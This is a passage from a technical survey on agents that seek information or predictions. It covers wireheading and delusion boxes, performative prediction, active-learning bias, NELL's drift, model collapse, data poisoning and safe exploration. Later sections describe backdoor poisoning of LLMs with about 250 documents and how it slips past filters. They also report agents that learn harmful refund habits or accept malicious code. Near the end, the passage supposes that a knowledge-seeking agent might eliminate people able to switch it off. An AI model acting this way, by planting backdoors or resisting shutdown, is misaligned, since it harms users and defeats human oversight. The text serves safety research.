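The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still observe the world, but the prediction seeker has to replace everything it observes, so it becomes blind to the world. If the world can damage the prediction seeker's code, it needs information to protect itself, but gathering that information causes prediction errors.

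*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations, so that fake inputs bring it no closer to the goal. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard notes that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Does the knowledge seeker stay honest when there is noise?

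Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent will not "consistently" use the box. Their version of this agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date. A box that always outputs zeros looks the same in every world that has one, so the agent can only tell those worlds apart by observing the real world.

They argue for this but do not claim to prove it. The argument concerns an ideal agent that already knows the true world when it plans, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. It also assumes that worlds are deterministic.

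Suppose the box can draw on a random source, such as electrical noise. All the agent's hypotheses are deterministic programs, so each random bit contradicts about half of the remaining probability. A thousand random bits look to the agent like a thousand bits of knowledge, and the supply never runs out. (A random-number program that the agent wrote itself wouldn't have this effect on an ideal agent, which could predict the output. An agent with limited computing power might not be able to.)

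The agents' preferences separate clearly if the box sits in front of coin C, which has either two heads or two tails:

| Box program | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Show the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Always show heads | 0 | 0 |
| Show eight random bits | 8 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes prediction error chooses the constant display, one that maximizes entropy chooses the random display, and only one that maximizes information gain looks at the coin.

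So the claim about the 2011 agent fails when the agent has access to noise. Orseau said much the same in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He conceded that the agent works only in deterministic worlds, that it might stare at an untuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. For such an agent, the argument against using the delusion box is stronger than Ring and Orseau's original one. By the data-processing inequality, altering an observation cannot add information about the world, so the agent can never learn more about the world through the box than by observing it directly.

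An agent that relies on a shortcut such as RND lacks this protection, because a box that produces endless new pictures would keep rewarding it. Once an ideal agent has learned everything it can, it also has no reason to prefer the real world to the box.

### Hidden incentives to shift the data

The agents described so far plan ahead with prediction as their goal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether ordinary training can produce the same behavior when nobody intends it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance, and hidden if training wouldn't teach the algorithm to act on that incentive.

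In one test, a model predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. If the predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best forecast would be zero for both. But when the model predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average squared error on B and removes all the error on A. If A has a variance of 1, the total average squared error falls by 0.75 per step.

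Gradient descent, the usual training method, almost never found this trade, because it adjusts the forecast to fit the number that just appeared, while the benefit arrives a step later on the other number. Krueger and colleagues got a different result when they added *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A model that happens to predict high for B gets better results and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the models often learned to sacrifice accuracy on B, especially when replacements were frequent.

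The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agents counted only their current reward, so they should have defected. Again, they did defect when trained without a population, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

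Counting only the current reward isn't a complete safeguard, even without a population. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent acted at random on a tenth of its moves. With that randomness, defecting earns −0.45 on average during a long spell of defection, and cooperating earns −0.05 during a long spell of cooperation. An agent that compares estimates formed in different spells can conclude that cooperating is at least as good as defecting.

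Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then helps whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage in selection. Context swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

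They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its subject, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. This happened even without population-based training, because the shift is built into the simulation, but population-based training sped it up and changed readers' interests more. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also caused more shift than equally accurate models trained without it. Context swapping didn't work well here. The simulation shows how selection can strengthen the incentive to cause such shifts, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real news site.

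### Self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast can also change the event it is about. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Other forecasts prevent what they predict, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a framework for both cases. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

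performatively stable: θ\* minimizes E[ loss(z; θ) ] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ\*)

performatively optimal: θ\* minimizes E[ loss(z; θ) ] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best predictor of the data it brings about. An optimal model has the lowest loss after counting its effect on the data, and it need not be stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes stable models as fixed points of retraining, meaning that deploying one, collecting new data and training again gives the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) says, equivalently, that the data a stable predictor brings about cannot refute the claim that it is optimal.

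Suppose that after a public forecast q, a bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.7q, and a more fragile bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.7q. The forecaster's loss is its surprisal at the outcome.

| Bank | Forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdier | 33% (stable) | 33% | 0.92 |
| Sturdier | 4% (optimal) | 13% | 0.65 |
| More fragile | 67% (stable) | 67% | 0.92 |
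| More fragile | 96% (optimal) | 87% | 0.65 |

Only the stable forecasts match the outcome probabilities they produce. The optimal forecasts lower the entropy of the outcome but introduce some KL divergence between the outcome probabilities and the forecast. Lowering the entropy makes failure less likely for the sturdier bank, but it raises the more fragile bank's chance of failure from 67% to 87%, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

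A forecaster scored by a *proper scoring rule*, such as surprisal, normally gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The bank example shows that this can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies this problem for an oracle AI, which only makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own. For yes-or-no questions, the paper develops scoring rules that can limit dishonesty to as small an amount as desired.

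When several forecasts would each come true if announced, honesty alone doesn't determine which one to make. If announcing a 2% chance of failure leads to a 2% chance, and announcing 60% leads to a 60% chance, both forecasts are honest. A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss chooses 2%, because its expected loss is 0.14 bits rather than 0.97. It would choose 98% over 60% for the same reason, if that forecast would also come true. Retraining doesn't compare the losses of these forecasts, and the one it settles on can depend on the initial forecast.

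Stable models can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods for finding a stable point converge to the model with the highest loss, when the loss accounts for the model's effect on the data.

### Which training set-ups create the incentive

Whether a model learns to change its data depends on what the training method compares, and not only on the loss:

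| Training set-up | Does training reward changing the data? |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed dataset | No, because the data cannot respond |
| Gradient descent on data that the deployed model influences | Not directly, because each update treats the data as given |
| Selection among models by their results in use | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward, over many steps | Yes |
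| The same, counting only the current step | Not for later effects in principle, but Q-learning sometimes failed |

Counting only the current step doesn't help in the bank example, because the forecast affects the outcome it is scored on. Gradient descent that treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast settles at a forecast of 33% for the sturdier bank. Reinforcement learning that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the best scores moves toward 4%. Context swapping wouldn't prevent this, since the forecaster gets the better score before the swap.

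A developer can therefore introduce the incentive without changing the loss, for example by deploying several versions of a recommender and keeping the one that predicts best. Tests may also miss the incentive. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may not pursue an incentive if the incentive is too weak or the learner has trained too little. In their news simulation, population-based training increased the shift only among the more accurate models.

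## Biased, poisoned and self-generated data

A news site that drives away readers with mixed tastes ends up with data that no longer represent the public. A learner can get unrepresentative data without influencing anyone, because its acquisition score determines which examples enter the training set. Even a score with no faults can cause this bias, and it can also let in the learner's own mistakes or items that an attacker planted for the learner to find.

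### Selection bias

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 90 easy items in a pool and a loss of 1.0 on each of 10 hard ones. Its average loss on the pool is 0.19. If the learner spends half of its labels on each group, the average loss on the labeled items is 0.55, almost three times the pool average. Training on those labels also minimizes a loss in which the hard group counts for half instead of a tenth.

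*Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each item's loss by its group's share of the pool and dividing by the group's share of the labels. Easy items get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and hard items get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which restores the right average:

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.19

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used weights of this kind for a learner that sees items one at a time and decides on each as it arrives. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted them to a fixed pool, where simple weights are slightly wrong because the pool shrinks with every item the learner takes. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N items, they use

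weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ]

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that item from those still available. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1.

The correction works only if every item has some chance of selection, which rules out a learner that always takes the highest-scoring item. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing items at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or picking a uniformly random item some fixed share of the time. If the learner could never pick the hard items in the example, the corrected estimate would omit their contribution of 0.10 and be only 0.09.

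With the right weights, selected labels can estimate a model's loss more accurately than random ones. Each weighted loss in the example is either 0.18 or 0.20, so a single label gives nearly the right estimate. Ten random labels would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.08, because their average depends heavily on how many hard items they include. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes exact if the learner picks items with probability proportional to their loss, although it can't know the losses beforehand.

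The weights also improved training when Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data. But when they trained a neural network to classify handwritten digits, the weights made it slightly less accurate, and in other neural network tests the weights made little difference or did slight harm.

A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the best line depends on where most of the data lie. A neural network can fit different regions almost separately, so the distribution of the data matters less. It also overfits, meaning that its loss is lower on the training items than on new ones. Choosing hard items raises the training loss, which partly offsets the overfitting, and the weights remove only the effect of choosing hard items. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend weighting mainly for evaluation and for simple models. They also looked at the 15 most-cited papers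 that built on Gal and colleagues' work and used neural networks for active learning on images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

MacKay noticed the bias in 1992 but dismissed it, arguing that a Bayesian learner's conclusions depend on the data it saw, not on why it chose them. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the model is correct.

### Groups that the learner never samples

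Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how badly selection can go when no available hypothesis fits all the data. Their items lie along a line in four groups:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | positive |

The learner has to choose a single cutoff and call everything to its right positive. It starts with a few random labels, which probably all come from the two large groups, and puts its first cutoff between them, inside group 3. It then keeps labeling the item closest to the cutoff, so every later label comes from group 3. The learner ends up with the cutoff in the middle of that group and an error of 5%, because it misclassifies all of group 2. A cutoff to the left of group 2 would have an error of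 only 2.5%, but the learner won't find it even with infinitely many labels.

More random labels at the start make this less likely. A set of 10 includes none from group 2 about 60% of the time, and a set of 50 about 8%. Even if the learner finds group 2, one positive label from it counts for little against hundreds of labels from group 3, so the learner keeps its cutoff unless it also weights the labels. With the right weights, group 2 counts for 5% of the data and the negative half of group 3 for 2.5%, so the learner switches to the better cutoff.

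Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to first sort the unlabeled items into a tree of clusters. The learner then labels random items within each cluster, splits clusters whose labels are mixed, and labels few more items in clusters that are nearly uniform. If the items form a few nearly uniform clusters, the number of labels the learner needs is roughly proportional to the number of clusters.

This method tends to oversample noisy data. Suppose two clusters are the same size. In the first, 5% of the items have the minority label, and splitting the cluster further would separate them. In the second, the two labels are evenly mixed, and remain so however the learner splits the cluster. The method requests about ten times as many labels from the second cluster, where it can learn nothing, and does worse than random sampling.

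### The Never-Ending Language Learner

Biased selection can mislead a learner even if every label is right. A learner that labels its own data can also make mistakes and then train on them.

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, was an early program of this kind. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, built it to read the web 24 hours a day and collect facts. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then repeated three steps:

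1. Its components searched web pages for new facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", another read lists and tables, and others used the form of a word or rules inferred from earlier facts.
2. It promoted a candidate fact to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components proposed it.
3. The components retrained on the enlarged collection of beliefs.

NELL never withdrew a belief. After 67 days it had 242,453 of them. To estimate how many were right, people checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run:

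| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct, in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

The fall is much too large to be sampling error. Carlson and colleagues warn that labeling errors can accumulate in this kind of learning, a problem called *semantic drift*. This can happen in the component that learned phrases, which gave a candidate supported by c of its phrases a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Four phrases gave 0.94, enough for promotion, even if NELL had learned all four from the same false belief.

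Carlson and colleagues tried to limit drift by using components that make different kinds of errors. If two components each make a particular error 10% of the time, independently, they make it together only 1% of the time. But NELL's components all retrained on the same beliefs, which tends to make their errors more alike. Drift probably doesn't explain all of NELL's fall in accuracy, because a program that reads the web finds the most frequently mentioned facts first, and the rest are harder to get right.

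Nobody could have detected the decline from NELL's probabilities, because every belief had passed the same test for promotion. The random sample made it detectable with only 300 checks. Carlson and colleagues planned to let a person correct NELL for 10 to 15 minutes a day, though in this run people did little more than approve its inferred rules. Later versions could delete beliefs and received tens of thousands of human corrections. Their reading accuracy improved over the following years, but some errors persisted. For example, NELL came to label phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions on a sports team with high confidence.

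### Model collapse

NELL continued to read pages that people had written, whereas some generative models train on the output of earlier models. The decline in quality that can result is called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024.

An example shows the mechanism. A model estimates the average height of a population from 100 people, then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate. Each later model re-estimates the average and generates 100 more. Every batch adds a new sampling error. If each batch replaces the previous one, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. If all the data accumulate, the g-th batch is 1/g of the total, so it adds only 1/g² as much variance as it would by replacing the earlier data. The table gives the variance of the estimate, with the variance from the 100 real people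 alone set to 1.

| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

With accumulation, the variance cannot exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this number and explains that people can avoid collapse by keeping the original data at every generation, even if they don't distinguish it from the synthetic data.

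Replacing the original data with generated data also reduces variety. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time, and when it is missing, a model that estimates probabilities by counting will never generate it again. Keeping the original data in the training set prevents this loss.

Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data in the training set prevents model collapse. Some early experiments suggested that a fixed stock of real data only delays it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents collapse, and that the earlier evidence fits this conclusion better than it fits a mere delay. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. It also finds that larger models generally suffer more when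 the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and looks for a lasting gap. *Position* (2025) stresses whether the error grows without limit, and points out that under accumulation it doesn't, even though the real share of the data falls toward zero. Both can be true. If a tenth of the heights come from a generator that makes everyone 2 cm too tall, the estimated average is 0.2 cm too high however much data the learner collects. That is a lasting error, but it doesn't grow. And in the table, accumulation never does better than using the 100 real people alone, because nobody checks or corrects the artificial heights. (Code that a program has tested is different, since the test adds information the model didn't have.)

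The latest work agrees that training only on synthetic data is harmful, but there is no generally accepted figure for how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data. It also says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that a high enough ratio of real data is critical for stability. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum rate of drift for a simplified case in which synthetic data fully replaces real data, but says that keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

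A learner that selects its own data can lose this protection without anyone deciding to remove the original data. Models usually generate text by favoring probable words, so their text tends to have a low loss under similar models. A filter that keeps low-loss text would keep much of the synthetic text and discard much of the human text. Since the loss can't be used to determine who wrote a passage, a developer who wants to keep a fixed share of human data has to record each document's source when the system collects it, and filter human and synthetic text separately.

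### Planted data that looks informative

An attacker who knows roughly how a learner chooses its data can plant examples that fit the criterion. Suppose someone adds 100 misleading scans to the hospital's pool of 100,000. If the learner picked 300 scans at random, it would pick 0.3 of the planted ones on average. If the attacker makes the model highly uncertain about all of them, uncertainty sampling could pick all 100, poisoning a third of the training set.

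Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, demonstrated an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The planted images carry a pattern that makes the learner select them and teaches the model to associate the pattern with a label the attacker has chosen. The pattern is faint enough that human labelers still give the images that label. For example, an attacker could add the pattern to harmless advertisements, and labelers would correctly mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the model might also accept an offensive advertisement that carries the pattern. In a test on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform for labeling data, all the planted images passed the selection step, and workers gave 98.1% of them the intended label.

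The labels in the advertisement example are correct, so rechecking them would find nothing wrong. Discarding unusual items isn't a good defense either, because a learner that chooses informative data seeks unusual items. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), a later study of attacks that leave the labels correct, calls for security analyses of active learning that account for the selection rule. Unlabeled data are also an easy target in general. Carlini (2021) notes in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that people review them less than labeled data, and found that planting examples equal to 0.1% of a dataset was enough to manipulate a model.

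Even 0.1% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need far less. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the intended behavior was producing gibberish.

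The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

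These backdoors are simple, and today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks or models. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, a filter can help or harm. A filter that keeps a random tenth of the web would force an attacker to plant about 2,500 documents to get 250 through, while one that ranks the planted documents highly would let all 250 through. Souly and colleagues' documents consisted largely of random tokens, which have a very high loss, so a rule that selects high-loss documents would favor them and one that selects low-loss documents would remove most of them. An attacker could get past the low-loss rule with documents that read like ordinary text.

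The random checks that exposed NELL's errors would be nearly useless here. If a training set of 260 billion tokens contains about 260 million documents, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one of the 250 poisoned documents. Held-out tests would also miss the backdoor unless they happened to contain the trigger, because the model behaves normally without it.

Checking where data come from is more promising. A developer can limit how many documents any one site or user contributes, and hold back material from new sources until someone has reviewed it. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out, because an attacker can spread documents over many sites. For active learning, it also helps to inspect the items the learner selected instead of the whole pool. In the hospital example, a random check of ten selected scans would include at least one planted scan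 98% of the time, but the person checking would still have to recognize it.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also become less safe through its own experience, without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this *misevolution* in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and tested for it in agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflows.

All the tested models that had trained on self-written coding tasks with the Absolute Zero method gave fewer safe responses on safety benchmarks than before the self-training. In two longer runs, checked every ten training steps, safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One plausible explanation is that such tasks never require the model to refuse anything, so training doesn't maintain the habit of refusing. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe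 responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Changes outside the weights had large effects too. In one test, a coding agent summarized useful strategies from three rounds of software tasks and kept them in its memory. In another, a program searched for the best way to combine several attempts at a coding problem. Shao and colleagues then asked both systems to write harmful code:

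| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after an added safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Way of combining attempts | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The test of the first system compared an agent with a memory to the same agent without one, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of filling the prompt with coding advice. The second system became more harmful because its final step favored the most detailed answer, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

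Agents can also learn bad behavior from accurate records. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent that remembered its past conversations behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had begun to offer refunds it shouldn't have. The rating accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction but left out the cost to the company.

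To test this more widely, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had earned high ratings, against the interests of the users or the company. None of the models did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the experiences by hand, the result shows how easily such records can mislead an agent but gives little evidence of how often they arise in practice. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the average rate of this behavior from 71.8% to 51.4%.

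Tools that an agent collects from the internet can also come from hostile sources. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was only 7.3%. Warning that model to check each project for safety raised its rate to 69%, but it still used almost a third of the malicious projects.

A fixed set of safety tests, which the agent never trains on or stores in memory, can detect this kind of decline. The tests must be frequent, since the customer-service agent changed within ten rounds, and they must cover what the agent's own score leaves out. Ren and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s that undoes a program's changes to itself unless they lead to faster long-term gains in reward. That method would have kept the refund habit, because the customers gave high ratings. A developer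 with a record of which experience led to which change could delete the memory of that first refund, but a habit trained into the weights is much harder to remove.

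## Harm done while gathering information

Expected information gain measures only what an agent expects to learn from an experiment, so it leaves out any damage, expense or intrusion the experiment causes. A developer who deletes the agent's memory of a bad refund, or restores an earlier copy of its weights, may still be unable to undo what the agent did while collecting data.

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a footbridge can carry an extra ton, and starts with even odds. It has three possible experiments (the first two scores are made up):

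| Experiment | Expected information gain (bits) | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public inspection reports | 0.4 | None |
| Read the engineer's private email | 0.6 | Loss of privacy |
| Put an extra ton on the bridge | 1 | Possible loss of the bridge |

The agent loads the bridge because only that experiment is certain to settle the question. A learner that sends scans to a radiologist never faces this choice, since labeling a scan costs money but does not change the scan.

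Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the world is *ergodic*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. That is reasonable for a video game that restarts after each death, but not when the agent can cause damage it cannot undo, such as the collapse of a bridge.

### An agent that has to try everything

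*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies exploration without that assumption. Its theorem is about *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every computable world, the reward such an agent can expect eventually approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. This requirement is weak because an agent can meet it after any number of early mistakes. Even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better there.

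The theorem also assumes that the true world doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to give it at least some fixed probability of happening.

One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself. The theorem also holds for any other event, such as the collapse of a bridge.

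The first part of the proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing an unlabeled switch, but presses it only ten times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh press, and gives maximal reward forever after it.
3. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it doesn't press the switch an eleventh time in the second world either.
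4. In the second world, it therefore keeps missing a much higher reward that is one press away. It isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of presses and for any computable course of action. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance that 500 presses destroy it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. This probability approaches 1 as the number of presses grows without limit.

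This requires the risk per press to stay above some fixed level. If the risk halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total risk never exceeds 2%. The agent's destruction by the switch then counts as inaccessible under the theorem, so the term includes dangers that shrink this quickly.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. Such an agent can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. For example, if the switch appears only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the share of steps at which the agent could press it shrinks toward zero.

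Neither version gives a timescale, so the agent could wait so long between presses that the switch does no damage in any period people care about.

### What happens without the assumptions

An agent that has found a way to get near-maximal reward forever could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that giving an agent such a reward would basically freeze its policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents researchers have designed so far keep trying everything even with such a reward.

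One of those agents uses Thompson sampling. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* similarly predicts that posterior sampling, a method of the same type, will eventually fall into any trap.

Requiring an agent to do well in every computable world is harder to defend. The second world in the proof is absurd, and an agent that didn't have to do well there could leave the switch alone. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

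A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs, may also stop testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B either pays nothing ever, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives "never" a probability of 50% and "from the start" 25%, and spreads the rest over later starting points. It discounts rewards by 10% per step. On a scale where 1 is the maximal reward at every step, its options are worth:

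| Situation | Try B once | Stay with A |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59 | 0.5 |
| After B paid nothing at step 100 | At most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.46 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore tries B at the start, but after a failure at step 100 it never tries B again. If B starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will receive half the reward it could have from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring when exploration is dangerous. But when the agent stops depends on its prior, and an agent with a reckless prior could still press a dangerous switch.

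### Why an information seeker avoids traps

Orseau and colleagues showed that the information-seeking agent, which maximizes the expected change in its own beliefs, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns reward. *AIXIjs* cites a proof that the agent is asymptotically optimal in general environments, but that proof concerns the information the agent gains.

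This difference affects the second step of the switch argument. A world can give maximal reward forever after the eleventh press, but it can't give maximal information forever to an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite, so nothing forces the information seeker to keep pressing.

The agent also has a reason to avoid traps, because it learns nothing more once it is trapped. Suppose it has 20 bits left to learn elsewhere and finds a door. Going through has a 50% chance of locking it in an empty room forever, and it finds out whether it is trapped as soon as it enters.

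| Plan | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Go through the door now | 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 |
| Learn everything else and never go through | 20 |
| Learn everything else, then go through | 21 |

The agent would go through the door only once it had nothing else to learn, and an agent that considers every computable world may never reach that point.

Its caution also depends on planning far enough ahead. BayesExp and Inq, two of the asymptotically optimal agents covered by the theorem, also explore by seeking information, but only in bursts of limited length. With one step left in a burst, an agent that goes through the door gains one bit and loses nothing within that burst. This is probably why seeking information doesn't keep them out of traps. An agent also can't deliberately avoid a trap that none of its hypotheses predicts.

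The same reasoning does not protect other people. Suppose the door might lock in a passerby, and the agent can watch from outside. The agent then loses no future information by opening the door, so its expected total is 21 bits whether it opens the door now or later. An information seeker likewise has a reason to preserve a library only until it has read every book.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It might learn enough about steel from small samples to predict when a bridge will fail. But if it would learn this faster by loading the bridge, it still scores higher by doing so.

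An information-seeking agent may even have a reason to act against people. Ring and Orseau expect a knowledge-seeking agent to try to survive so it can keep learning. They suggest that a different agent, which pursues a fixed goal, could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A knowledge-seeking agent could use the same methods, and the threats would include the people able to switch it off.

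### Putting a price on harm

An obvious remedy is to subtract the expected harm from the score:

score = expected information gain − λ × expected harm

where λ sets the price of harm in bits. Suppose reading the engineer's email counts as 5 units of harm, and loading the bridge as 50 (a 50% chance of losing something worth 100).

| Experiment | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
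| Read the public reports | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Read the private email | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Load the bridge | −4 | 0.5 |

The agent reads the public reports under the higher penalty, but under the lower one it reads the email and still spares the bridge. A developer therefore has to set the penalty for each kind of harm, and the agent has to predict the harm before it acts. If its model assigns zero probability to a bridge collapse, it applies no penalty to actions that could cause one.

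In their review of earlier work, Cohen and colleagues list several methods that penalize risk or limit how much the reward can vary. Other methods let the agent explore in a simulator, which is safe, but the agent can learn only what the simulator contains. Still others allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state. Whether these prevent harm depends on what the developer includes in the state. A robot that knocks over a vase can go back to where it was standing, so these methods would permit the accident if the state recorded only the robot's position.

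### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an idealized agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee keeps beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it either hands control to the mentor or takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward over time. The probability of handing over control is

exploration probability = Σ over m and k of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min{ 1, (η / m) × V(m, k) }

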